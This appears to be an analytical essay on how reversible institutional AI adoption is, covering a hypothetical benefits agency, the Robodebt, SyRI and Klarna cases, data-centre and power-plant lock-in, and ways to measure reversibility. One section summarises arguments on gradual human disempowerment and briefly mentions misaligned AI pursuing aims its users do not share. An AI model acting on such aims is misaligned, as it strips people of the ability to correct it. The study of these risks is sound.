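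Governments can make some of these steps easier to undo. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, bars cloud providers from requiring more than two months' notice from customers who want to switch. As passed, it also bans switching charges from January 2027. Such rules would help the agency move to another supplier's AI, but they would do much less to help it stop using AI, because it would still need the caseworkers, a form that people can assess and a change in the law.

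### Power to decide and something to fall back on

Tran thinks an institution needs both a workable alternative (retained option value) and a way for evidence of a problem to reach someone who has to respond to it and has the power to act (authoritative corrigibility).

An institution can lack either a workable alternative to its AI system or a process for deciding whether to drop it, as two hypothetical hospitals show. In the first, an oversight committee can order the AI suspended, but the hospital cannot safely treat patients without it. The second could easily move to another system, but nobody is obliged to consider evidence that it should. The first hospital needs money, staff and practice at working without the AI. The second needs a rule that makes a named person answer complaints, which might cost almost nothing. An advisory panel would not be enough if its findings never reached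 the people who control the contract.

Both conditions are easy to overestimate from documents. Tran regards a right to end the contract, or a list of other suppliers, as weak evidence that an institution could leave. Better evidence would be a successful trial migration, a funded continuity plan, or staff who still know the job. The benefits agency had the right to leave throughout, but switching the AI off for a week in the second year would have exposed the problem. The agency would have learned, while there were still caseworkers to rehire, how many claims its staff could decide without the AI.

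Such precautions cost money every year, and Tran does not suggest that an institution should keep every option open. It could keep only part of the old system. For example, the agency might keep enough caseworkers to decide the most urgent tenth of claims by hand, which would protect the applicants least able to wait.

### Institutions that no longer need people

The benefits agency still tries to serve its applicants. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that if institutions that ran on AI gradually stopped trying to serve people, those people might be unable to make them start again.

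Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions have never been able to work without human labour and thought. Governments need taxpayers, so they have reason to educate them and keep them productive. They also need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials, who can bend a cruel rule. Kulveit and colleagues think that people underrate this dependence because they have never seen a society without it.

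If AI did most of the work, governments could get their revenue from the profits of AI companies and use machines for policing and administration. Elections might continue, but a government that ignored voters would lose much less than it would today. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which get revenue from sources such as oil and so depend less on their citizens.

This could happen without anyone planning it. Firms that insisted on human decisions would lose business to firms that didn't, and states would fear falling behind their rivals. Attempts to fix one problem could also make another worse. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could live without jobs, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible.

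On this account, people would lose the power to undo other changes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence over important decisions and have no realistic way to regain it. Delegation alone does not meet this condition, because people often hand over decisions while keeping the power to take them back. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes how they could lose that power too. Each time an institution bypasses human judgement, it becomes less able to use it, until people still have the vote but lack the expertise and standing to challenge the AI's decisions.

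The comparison with oil states gives the argument only weak support. In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, using data that for some countries went back to 1800, found that reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make countries less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied that a harmful effect does appear from the 1970s, when governments began to take more of the oil revenue. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can outlast some of the dependence on citizens that helped create them. But even the richest oil state needs human soldiers and officials, so none of these countries shows what would happen if a government could do without them.

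One criticism of the argument comes from *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes that AI agents should operate through a new kind of company with human owners. It objects that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to keep those rights, but doubt that the rights would still have much effect. In the benefits agency, for instance, a new minister could win an election by promising to bring back human caseworkers, but the agency would have only 40, too few to carry out the promise.

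*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, objects that if wages disappeared, income would still go to people, because people own the capital. Governments could also tax anything AI systems earned. According to the notes, ordinary citizens might lose power, but it is unclear how the leaders of a few states and companies would lose theirs. Those leaders could ask an honest AI adviser what was about to happen, and they are few enough to agree on a response. On this view, either a small number of people end up with power, or the AI systems are misaligned, meaning they pursue aims their users do not share.

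This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it is much less reassuring about reversibility, which depends on who would have to reverse the change. A citizen with no capital and no job would find it about as hard to regain influence from a few hundred rich people as from a set of machines. It might even be harder, since the rich people would have a clear interest in stopping her.

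The notes also include an argument for waiting. Because the process is gradual, people will understand it better once it has begun, and they will have more capable AI to help them respond. This argument depends on people noticing the problem while they can still act on it. The benefits agency could have recovered fairly easily in its second year, but almost nothing seemed to be wrong then.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues from a sociological perspective that the scenario includes every kind of feedback that makes the problem worse and hardly any that would slow it down. People who lose their work or their independence tend to organise, as English textile workers did when they smashed machines in 1811 and 1812. More recently, Hollywood's writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European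 Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different laws, which makes a single worldwide outcome less likely.

Differences between countries help keep AI adoption reversible, because a country that kept its human institutions could help others rebuild theirs. The history of resistance is less encouraging. The machine-breakers lost, and although the striking writers had some success, a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues predict that employers will stop needing them.

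### Three systems that people did withdraw

No government can yet do without people, so nobody can test the full argument. But institutions have withdrawn some automated systems, and those cases show what made them do it. They are probably the easier cases, since they exclude any system that an institution could not drop.

Australia's Robodebt scheme used automation far simpler than modern AI. From 2016 the government took welfare recipients' yearly incomes from tax records, spread them evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the results with what people had reported. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and claimed benefits in the second half would seem to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which they had truthfully reported no income. The government then demanded the benefits back unless the person could prove they were entitled to them, sometimes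 with payslips several years old.

Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method did not fit the law. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled against individual debts, but the government did not appeal to a higher court, so no ruling bound it in other cases. The government stopped relying on averaged income alone in November 2019, five years after the first warning and about three years after the scheme began on a large scale. Shortly afterwards, it conceded a Federal Court case brought by a recipient, Deanna Amato.

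The delay had little to do with technology, because officials could still investigate suspected overpayments individually. In Tran's terms, the government had a workable alternative, but nobody was required to act on the evidence. The government later repaid about A$750 million and in 2025 agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. These payments could not reverse every loss, and a royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after the government pursued them for debts.

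The Dutch government's System Risk Indication, or SyRI, combined records from several public bodies to flag addresses where someone might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Authorities used it mainly in poorer neighbourhoods. The law authorising it dated from 2014, and a group of civil rights organisations sued in 2018. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. The government did not appeal.

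SyRI was easy to give up because hardly anything depended on it. The newspaper *de Volkskrant* had reported in 2019 that the system had not uncovered any new fraud. The ruling ended SyRI but did not undo everything it had done. The law had not required anyone to tell people that the system had flagged them, so many could not have known there was anything to correct. The government continued to combine people's records in search of fraud, and parliament later passed a broader law that lets public bodies pool data, which critics called "Super SyRI".

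The Swedish payments company Klarna changed course much faster. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant, built with OpenAI, was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a human. The reversal took about fifteen months and no court case, because the person who could see the problem could also act on it, and because unhappy customers could go elsewhere, unlike people who depend on a benefits agency.

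Klarna only partly returned to human service. The new recruits were to work remotely and flexibly, somewhat like Uber drivers, rather than in the old jobs. The company also kept the assistant, and later in 2025 it estimated that the assistant did the work of 853 agents, more than before. Klarna could hire quickly because many people at other companies still answered customers' questions for a living. If the whole industry had automated first, Klarna would have had to train its recruits.

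## Data centres and power supply as long-lived commitments

Klarna could go back to human service without dismantling anything, because its assistant ran on other companies' computers. Those companies are adding data centres at a record rate, and utilities are building power stations to supply them. Some of what they build will wear out within a few years and some will last for decades, so whether anyone could undo the growth in computing capacity depends on the part.

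The data centre campus that Meta is building in Richland Parish, Louisiana, combines equipment and contracts that last for different lengths of time. Feeley (2026), in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*, reports that Meta expects most of its servers to last 5.5 years. Meta will lease the campus from a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl for an initial four years, with the option to extend. In 2025, the utility company Entergy won permission to build three gas-fired power stations to supply the campus, with a total capacity of about 2.3 gigawatts. Meta agreed to pay for power for 15 years, but gas-fired stations commonly run for 30 or more.

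Meta could leave after four years, but it has promised the joint venture a capped payment if it leaves within the first 16 years and the campus has lost too much value. That payment is part of Meta's revoking cost. If Meta left, the power stations would remain, and Entergy's other customers might have to help pay for them unless another large customer appeared.

### What lasts and what wears out

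| Part | How long it lasts or binds |
|---|---|
| Chips and servers | 5 to 6 years in company accounts |
| Data-centre buildings | 25 to 30 years or more |
| Transmission lines and substations | 40 years or more |
| Gas-fired power stations | 30 years or more |
| Power contracts | Often 15 to 20 years |

The estimated useful life of chips is the least certain. At the start of 2025, Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers to 5.5 years, while Amazon cut that of some of its own from six years to five. Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* quotes Amazon attributing its cut to the faster pace of AI development.

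The investor Michael Burry thinks the big companies overestimate how long their equipment will last. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, cites his calculation that they will understate the cost of ageing equipment by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replies that better software keeps old hardware productive. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October 2026 that even Nvidia's older H100 chip was worth more than a year earlier. But he attributed this to a shortage of computing power, so old chips could lose value quickly if the shortage ended.

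Buildings last much longer. Amazon gives its data centres a useful life of more than 30 years. In July 2026, Microsoft raised its estimate for data centres and offices from 15 years to 25, citing its experience of running them.

Grid connections are slow to build as well as long-lasting. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that a new transmission line takes four to eight years to complete in a rich country. There is also a long queue for gas turbines. GE Vernova, one of the main manufacturers, ended 2025 with orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts, roughly four years of production. A reservation is much easier to undo than a power station, since a customer who cancels loses only a deposit.

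Power contracts can outlast several generations of chips. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a nuclear reactor in Pennsylvania for 20 years, and will probably replace its servers at least three times in that period.

### What the companies spent and borrowed in 2026

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect capital spending of $720–740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. Between July and September they spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier.

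Most of this money probably goes on short-lived equipment. Microsoft told investors that about two thirds of its $41 billion of capital spending between April and June went on short-lived assets, mainly processors. If all four companies divide their spending in the same way, about $490 billion of the 2026 total will go on equipment that they will write off within six years, and the other $240 billion or so on longer-lived assets such as buildings. If those were written off over 25 years, they would still have about three quarters of their book value when the last of the 2026 chips had been fully written off.

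The totals leave out much of what lasts longest, because utilities build most of the power stations and transmission lines, and some leases don't count as capital spending. According to The Irish Times' *Microsoft signs $130bn in data centre leases* (2026), Microsoft had taken on leases worth $130 billion. When it lengthened the assumed life of its buildings, accounting rules excluded more of its future leases from capital spending, so its spending forecast for the year fell although its plans had not changed.

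The companies are also borrowing heavily. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* calculates that the same four companies and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than the cash from their operations. Only Microsoft did not have to draw on reserves or raise money. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England expects large technology companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That is more than double the previous year's amount and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

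The Bank puts these companies' total AI-related exposure, including commitments not recorded as debt in their accounts, at more than $4 trillion. Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reports the Bank's warning that such arrangements could come under strain if people expected less revenue from AI. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

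In February 2026 Google's parent company, Alphabet, sold bonds that fall due in a hundred years, which is longer than anything they pay for will last. Having interest to pay gives a company a strong reason to keep its data centres busy, though a bond doesn't oblige it to keep using AI.

### Why a power station keeps running after a bad investment

Suppose, with invented figures, that a gas-fired power station costs $2 billion to build and produces 6 million megawatt-hours a year for 30 years. Fuel and staff cost $30 per megawatt-hour. Repaying investors with an 8% return takes about $180 million a year, which is another $30 per megawatt-hour. A company should therefore build the station only if it expects to sell the power for at least $60 per megawatt-hour.

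If AI demand is lower than expected and the price drops to $45 soon after the station opens, the investment has failed. But the owner still earns $90 million a year more by running the station than by closing it. The $2 billion is a sunk cost, which the owner cannot get back whatever it does next, so it should not affect the decision to keep running. Even if the owner went bankrupt, a buyer could purchase the station for about $1 billion, run it exactly as before and earn 8%. At any price between $30 and $60, an owner would keep the existing station open, but nobody would build another like it.

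The range is narrower if the site has another use. If the owner could sell the land and grid connection for $375 million and earn 8% on that money elsewhere, staying open would cost it $30 million a year, or $5 per megawatt-hour. It should therefore close once the price falls below $35.

The reactor in Microsoft's contract is the undamaged unit at Three Mile Island, the site of America's worst nuclear accident. Its owner shut it in 2019 because electricity prices had fallen too low for it to make money, even though its licence ran until 2034. Constellation, which now owns it, estimated in 2024 that reopening it would cost about $1.6 billion. Microsoft's promise to buy power for 20 years made it worth paying that much to reverse the closure.

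Sunk costs keep a data centre open for less time, because its owner has to buy new chips every few years. Rajgopal explains that a company deciding whether to keep or replace a chip should consider what the chip will earn, which may have little to do with what it cost. When the chips need replacing, the owner has to decide again whether to make most of the investment. If chips make up two thirds of the cost of a data centre, the owner can refill the old building for a third less than a newcomer would spend to build and fill a new one. The saving shrinks if the new chips need different power and cooling equipment, as Rajgopal says they may.

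### Carbon lock-in

A government that wanted to protect the climate would find it harder to close the gas-fired station than to prevent its construction. Suppose the price of power stays at $70 per megawatt-hour and the station emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each megawatt-hour. A carbon tax of just over $25 a tonne would add more than $10 to the cost of each megawatt-hour and stop a company from building the station. Closing it once built would take a tax of more than $100 a tonne. If the station ran for its full 30 years, it would emit 72 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

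In his 2000 article *Understanding Carbon Lock-in*, Gregory Unruh described a wider version of this problem. He argued that industrial economies keep using fossil fuels, even when they know the damage this does and have affordable alternatives, because their technologies and institutions developed together. In the electricity industry, larger power stations made power cheaper, so people bought more appliances and utilities built more stations to run them. Regulators let utilities earn a return on what they built, universities trained engineers for the existing system, and banks preferred to lend for technology they knew. Each of these gave some group a reason to keep the existing system, in addition to the increasing returns that Arthur described.

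The regulators' role matters a great deal in Louisiana. The owner in the invented example loses money if the price falls to $45, but a regulated utility can often recover the cost of a power station from its customers, including households that have no interest in AI. It then bears less of the loss from building too much and has less reason to be careful.

Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) argue that AI's data centres and supply chains create infrastructure lock-in, because such long-lived and expensive assets are hard to change once in place. Their expert assessment for the German Informatics Society, *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, also describes cognitive and institutional lock-in. As large models trained on specialised chips become the standard approach, universities teach it and funders support it, which puts less power-hungry methods at a disadvantage.

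The researchers also describe a "governance lock-in", in which regulators focus on direct effects such as electricity use and pay less attention to supply chains or to what people do with AI. Companies then have little incentive to develop a fundamentally different kind of system. AI can also help older industries last longer. One expert they interviewed worried that it would keep oil and gas companies competitive for longer, much as fracking opened up reserves that had been out of reach.

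Schön and colleagues recommend that developers assess the environmental risks of a large expansion before it goes ahead. The carbon tax example supports this timing, since the tax needed for prevention was a quarter of the tax needed for closure. Their evidence on the strength of the lock-in is weaker. It comes from a review of other people's research and six interviews, which they present only as illustrations, and it includes no estimate of what leaving would cost. Governance lock-in seems the weakest of the three, because a legislature can widen a narrow reporting rule fairly easily unless the companies it covers have become powerful enough to block the change.

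A company can also commit to a long-lived power supply without committing to long-lived emissions. Microsoft's nuclear contract binds it for longer than Meta's contract in Louisiana, but the reactor burns no fossil fuel.

### Nuclear power in three countries

Whether a country can stop building something depends on its politics as well as its costs. Bergen compared the nuclear power programmes of India, France and the United States from 1945 to 1980, and found that people's ability to stop or change them had differed greatly.

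India's nuclear programme was the hardest to change. After independence in 1947, the country's leaders presented nuclear power as a way to become modern and self-reliant. The physicist Homi Bhabha drew up a three-phase plan in 1954 that still guided policy six decades later. A single government department, largely outside parliament's control, ran both civil and military work, and secrecy laws kept critics from learning about safety problems. The choice of reactor also favoured moving on to the second phase, because the first produced the plutonium for it. Yet in the figures Bergen uses, nuclear power supplied only about 4% of India's electricity.

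France got more than 75% of its electricity from nuclear power, but it changed its type of reactor. The atomic energy commission (CEA) had favoured a French gas-cooled design that was good at making plutonium for weapons. The state electricity company, EDF, argued that the programme should be judged by the price of its power, and by the end of the 1960s it had won the case for an American design. EDF was able to win because it already built and ran power stations and had its own engineers. Critics outside the two organisations had much less influence, and the programme kept growing.

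In the United States, people stopped the expansion of nuclear power. Private companies built the reactors, so rising costs could deter them. One agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted and regulated the industry. It chose not to publish the full 1964 revision of its accident study, partly because the higher risk estimates would have hurt the industry. In the 1970s environmental groups used the courts and new laws to challenge the agency, and in 1974 Congress split it up. The new regulator set stricter standards, costs rose, and by the end of the decade companies had stopped ordering new reactors. But the existing reactors kept running and producing waste. The country had stopped the technology's spread but had not undone its results, and Bergen treats these as separate abilities in discussing reversibility.

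Bergen explains the differences by arguing that a programme is hard to stop when its goals, organisations and machines support one another, and when its backers control the information and the decisions. Dependence on the technology does not explain the pattern, since France relied on nuclear power far more than India and still changed course in part. But three countries that differ in so many ways cannot prove Bergen's explanation. Bergen also left out Germany and Italy, which gave up nuclear power altogether, partly because they had not really developed their own reactors.

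Data centre construction in the United States looks more like the American nuclear programme than the Indian one. Private companies pay for it, and objectors can challenge it in court or before a state utility commission. But Schön and colleagues point out that governments increasingly treat AI as a contest for national power, and that companies withhold information about its environmental effects as a trade secret. On Bergen's account, both would make construction harder to stop. A country that wanted to keep the option of stopping could require companies to publish their power contracts, and could separate the officials who approve data centres from those who promote AI.

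### Why construction could still stop

People may well exaggerate the permanence of the AI build-out, because much of what companies announce never becomes a binding commitment. In 2025 Ohio's regulators ordered large new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they request, for up to 12 years, whether or not they use it. The utility then reported that requests had fallen from 30 gigawatts to 13.

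Investors were also losing patience in late 2026. PYMNTS cites a November survey in which 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the largest companies to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, and only 16% wanted companies in general to spend more. Bloomberg reports that some private lenders had become choosier about data centres. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* describes sharp falls in share prices, driven by doubts about AI companies' prospects, but limited effects on other markets.

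These doubts had not yet stopped much construction. At the end of October, the four largest spenders planned to invest about $80 billion more in 2026 than they had forecast in January. Microsoft had trimmed its forecast by $5 billion, but it did so because suppliers were delivering capacity late. Customers seemed committed too. None of the 180 technology executives at large American companies whom PYMNTS surveyed that summer planned to cut their AI budget.

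A crash would probably halt new projects much faster than it closed existing ones, for the same reason that the $45 power station stays open. A crash might even increase the use of AI. Feeley points out that canals, railways and long-distance fibre-optic cable outlasted many of the investors who paid for them. When telecoms companies failed in the early 2000s, others bought their cables cheaply and the price of moving data collapsed. Chips do not stay useful for as long as cables, but for a few years new owners could sell computing from bankrupt companies' data centres at very low prices.

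Local opposition can stop a project, but sometimes the developer just moves it. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre, and the developer continued with a revised plan outside the city limits. That October Microsoft dropped a proposal in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected. The company already had a much larger site a few miles away in Mount Pleasant, where the village board approved plans for 15 more data centres in January 2026.

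### Reusing the buildings and giving up the AI

The Mount Pleasant site shows that such infrastructure can be reused. In 2017 the electronics manufacturer Foxconn promised to build a $10 billion factory there, and public bodies and utilities paid for land, roads, water pipes and power lines. Foxconn built only a small part of the factory. Microsoft later took over much of the land, so some of the spending that had seemed wasted helped to build a data centre.

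If the AI boom ended, a data centre could be converted to another use and its grid connection could supply a factory or a new housing estate, which would reduce the waste. But the owner is more likely to look first for another customer who wants computing power. Zuckerberg says Meta is protected in this way because, if AI succeeds in general, "plenty of other people want all our compute". Meta could then reverse its investment without reducing the total amount of AI that people use. Similarly, if a hospital gave up its diagnostic system, the supplier would sell the spare capacity to someone else.

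Using less AI may not undo the environmental damage. If the power stations in Louisiana supplied homes instead of Meta, they would still burn gas. A society could also close every data centre and remain just as dependent on the work they had done. For example, a benefits agency that needed 600 caseworkers but had only 40 left would still be 560 short.

For the reversibility test, the lifetime of the equipment is a poor guide to how easily people could give up AI. If chips wear out in six years, their owners have regular chances to stop buying more, but a hospital that has trained no doctors to work without AI during that time may still need the chips replaced.

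## Measuring reversibility before it is needed

Nobody knows how long that hospital would take to restore unaided diagnosis, because no hospital has tried. Any measure of reversibility has this problem, because it has to estimate what would happen if people reversed a change, and they need that estimate most before anyone has tried.

The British technology scholar David Collingridge argued in 1980 that people could easily change a technology early in its life, but at that stage they nearly always know too little about the harm it will do. By the time they know, he wrote in a passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, "control has become costly and slow". His example was the car, which would have been easy to redesign in 1908, when nobody could have predicted its effect on city air. Today the effects are obvious, but so much else depends on cars that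 they are hard to change.

Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and fix it at little expense. He also listed signs that a technology will be hard to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. People can observe all of these signs in advance, but the signs don't cover lost training. By these signs, a gas-fired power station looks hard to give up. A hospital's subscription to a diagnostic AI looks easy to give up because the hospital builds nothing, even if it stops training doctors.

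In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, Croy (1996) objects that the cost of correcting a technology is hardest to measure when it is new. An engineer in 1908 who could not foresee air pollution could not have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. So the advice to choose the most correctable path requires predictions that Collingridge thought impossible. Croy thinks that prediction is a matter of degree, and that developers should keep at least some correctable options among those they pursue.

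The objection is strong for AI itself but weaker for what AI displaces. Nobody can say what AI will do in 2040, but an assessor can find out from hospitals how long it took to train a doctor in 2020, then ask what has changed since.

### Six methods

| Method | What people observe | What they infer | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated revoking cost and time | Today's prices and training times | The cost of going back later | Teachers and suppliers may have gone by then |
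| Planned drill without AI | A few days' work by people who agreed to stop | How they would manage for good | They know when it ends and can postpone the hard tasks |
| Service outage | Output while a system is down | How far people depend on it | People wait, or find a way round it |
| Tested supplier exit | Whether records and work can move | The ability to leave | The new supplier may also provide AI |
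| Staff and training places | Numbers of people and posts | The ability to rebuild | A headcount leaves out what people can do unaided |
| Tipping-point statistics | Slower recovery from small shocks | A threshold is near | They need long records, and some thresholds give no warning |

Estimates take the least effort of these. Verbruggen's three variables (how long effects last, the revoking cost and the available substitutes) specify what to estimate, but two assessors can still reach different answers. Assessors disagree even about computer commands, which anyone can run and then try to undo.

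*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 tools used by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, into five classes from "no effect" to "irreversible". Sufi then reviewed a sample with help from an AI and gave 148 ratings. Only 75 matched the draft list, while 67 put the tool in a class that was harder to undo and six in one that was easier. This wasn't an independent check, since Sufi is a co-author and mostly approved ratings that the AI had proposed. Some of the differences are still instructive because they came from assumptions about who would carry out the recovery and whether an outsider might already have seen the change.

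The pair also tested what happens when someone undoes an agent's edit. In one experiment, an agent edited a file, and then a colleague edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the colleague's every time. A more selective method removed only the agent's edit. When both had changed the same line, that method left the file unchanged for a person to sort out.

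A benefits agency that returned to its old paper form would have the same problem. Suppose that since the AI was introduced, staff have translated the form into six languages and added a question that catches urgent cases. Going back to the old form would lose both. An exit test should therefore check what would be lost in the reversal as well as whether the old arrangement works again, and the revoking cost should include those losses.

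Exit tests are better evidence than a termination clause, as Tran argues, but their results hold only for the conditions tested. *Who Can Change Course?* treats an alternative as feasible only for a specified decision, standard of service, budget and period. An agency that moves 1,000 closed files to a second supplier over a quiet weekend has learned little about whether it could move 300,000 live claims. If both suppliers use AI, the agency has also learned nothing about whether it could manage without AI.

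### Drills and outages

The closest thing to a planned drill in office work is a small diary study. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked frequent users in South Korea to give up AI chatbots for four working days. Ten people completed the study, six of them graduate students or undergraduates. They often underestimated how long their work would take. Some accepted lower standards, like the graduate student who stopped polishing emails to a professor, and some put tasks off until the study was over. One student would not have taken part if a coding assignment had been due that week.

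That student's remark shows how a drill can make people look more independent than they are. Volunteers choose a convenient week and leave the hardest work until afterwards. A drill can also make them look less independent, because four days is too short to get used to working differently. Two participants found that colleagues helped them more than the AI had, which they might have discovered sooner in a longer study. The most useful result of a drill is probably the list of tasks people avoided.

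A hospital can test some of this without withdrawing the AI from patients. It could have doctors record their own reading of a scan before they see the AI's, then compare the two. That would measure the doctors' skill, much as the colonoscopy studies did, but it would not show whether the hospital could keep up with a normal day's scans without the AI.

Outages avoid the problem of volunteers, because users don't choose when they happen. Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT was an unusually long outage, lasting about four weeks, and researchers have studied its effect on programmers using GitHub, a website for sharing code. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that Italian users' output fell by about 50% for two business days and then returned to normal. The paper suggests that they spent those days getting round the ban. A 2024 study by Kreitmeir and Raschky,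 which compared the four days before the ban with the four days after, found no significant overall effect on output.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana et al., 2025) compared Italy with France and Portugal over the whole ban, using data on 88,022 developers. Output in Italy fell by 6.4%, and developers' use of programming languages that were new to them fell by 8.4%. The estimated drops in output from the same ban are therefore a half, zero and about a sixteenth, depending partly on how long the researchers tracked developers. These estimates are weak evidence about programmers today, because ChatGPT was less than six months old when Italy banned it and nearly every developer in the study had learned to program without it.

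Recent outages are shorter but much more numerous. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 AI providers in 2025 and 2026 and compared it with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records when someone releases a new trading program and every trade the program makes. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of addresses releasing new trading programs fell to 67% of its normal level. It was still at 66% two days later and rebounded on the third day. Programs already in use kept trading as before.

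These traders appear to depend heavily on AI if we count new programs, but hardly at all if we count only trades. If the AI disappeared for good, the existing programs would keep working for a while, but Wu notes that traders have to keep rewriting them to stay competitive. An eight-hour outage ends long before the old programs become obsolete. In other settings, losing AI affects activity immediately. SMU, a university in Singapore, describes research by its accounting professor Cheng Qiang in which trading on the New York Stock Exchange fell by roughly 6% during eight major ChatGPT outages in 2023.

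A short outage can therefore mislead in either direction. Suppose an office finishes 20 reports a day with AI and 12 without it. In a one-day outage it would lose eight reports, or 40% of its daily output, but if the staff caught up over the next fortnight, the monthly total wouldn't change. Neither 40% nor zero is a good estimate of the effect of losing the AI permanently. The office would lose eight reports a day at first. It might then hire two thirds more staff and recover fully, at a higher cost, or it might find that nobody trained in the work was looking for a job. A short outage also leaves other people's expectations unchanged, so customers forgive a late report when they know the system will be back tomorrow.

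A quick rebound is not evidence of reversibility either. Wu's traders had their AI tools back when they released more programs on the third day. The rebound shows how easily people return to using AI, which is almost the opposite of what the reversibility test measures.

### How hysteresis stays hidden

Hysteresis, which kept the benefits agency from going back just by switching off its AI, is hard to detect in advance. A system with hysteresis can look exactly like one without it until someone tries to reverse the change.

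Suppose a college closes its interpreting course if fewer than 6 students apply. The teachers then leave, and the college will hire new ones only if at least 15 students apply. As AI translation spreads, applications fall from 20 to 10, and the course continues. When they fall further, to 5, the course closes. When they recover to 10, it stays closed, although 10 applicants were enough to keep it open before.

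A second college has the same rule for closing but would reopen with 6 applicants, because its teachers also work in another department. Until applications recover, the two colleges' records are identical, so an analyst with perfect data on the decline could not tell which would reopen.

A successful small reversal can also be misleading. If applications had fallen only to 10 and then returned to 20, the analyst would have seen a complete recovery at both colleges and might have concluded that interpreting courses recover from declines. Klarna's return to hiring human agents could be an example, since the rest of its industry had not yet automated.

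Ecologists have looked for ways to detect such thresholds in advance. In 2009 Marten Scheffer and colleagues reviewed evidence that many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. A simple model shows why this would be visible in the data:

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + e_t, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(x) = \frac{\sigma^2}{1-a^2}$$

Here $x_t$ is how far the system is from its normal state at time $t$, $e_t$ is a random shock with variance $\sigma^2$, and $a$ is the share of a disturbance that remains one period later. When $a$ is 0.5, half of each disturbance disappears every period and the variance of $x$ is about $1.3\sigma^2$. When $a$ is 0.9, the variance is about $5.3\sigma^2$. So if recovery slows, the system swings more widely even if the shocks are no larger, and each observation resembles the previous one more closely.

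The method has worked in at least one large experiment. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to an American lake, and reported in 2011 that the warning signs appeared more than a year before the lake's food web had finished changing. But ecologists can sample a lake every day and compare it with an undisturbed one nearby, whereas most figures on training arrive once a year, and AI has been in wide use for only about four years. Applications could also swing more widely because the economy had become less stable. And there would be no warning at the college, because its threshold is an administrative rule and applications would behave no differently at 7 than at 17.

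Even a reliable warning would indicate only that a threshold was near. The revoking cost depends on how far applications would have to recover before the course reopened, which the warning would not indicate.

### What official statistics leave out

Counts of staff and training places are better for ruling out a reversal than for showing that it would succeed. An agency with 40 caseworkers cannot do the work of 600. But even 600 caseworkers might be unable to make their own decisions after five years of approving an AI's. Counts can also understate the capacity to reverse, since they omit retired staff who would come back in an emergency.

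National statistics are even less informative. Tran examined the OECD's AI index, the International Monetary Fund's AI preparedness index and World Bank figures on topics such as research spending and broadband. None directly measures whether institutions have kept workable alternatives (Tran's retained option value) or how much expertise they have needlessly lost. The OECD's policy scores show that some formal arrangements exist, but not whether a complaint has ever changed a decision. These sources therefore leave correction and feasible exit largely unmeasured.

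The IMF's 2023 scores for readiness to adopt AI were 0.77 for the United States, 0.70 for France and 0.64 for China. A country could have the highest score even if none of its hospitals could manage without AI, so it would be a mistake to read a high score as a sign of independence.

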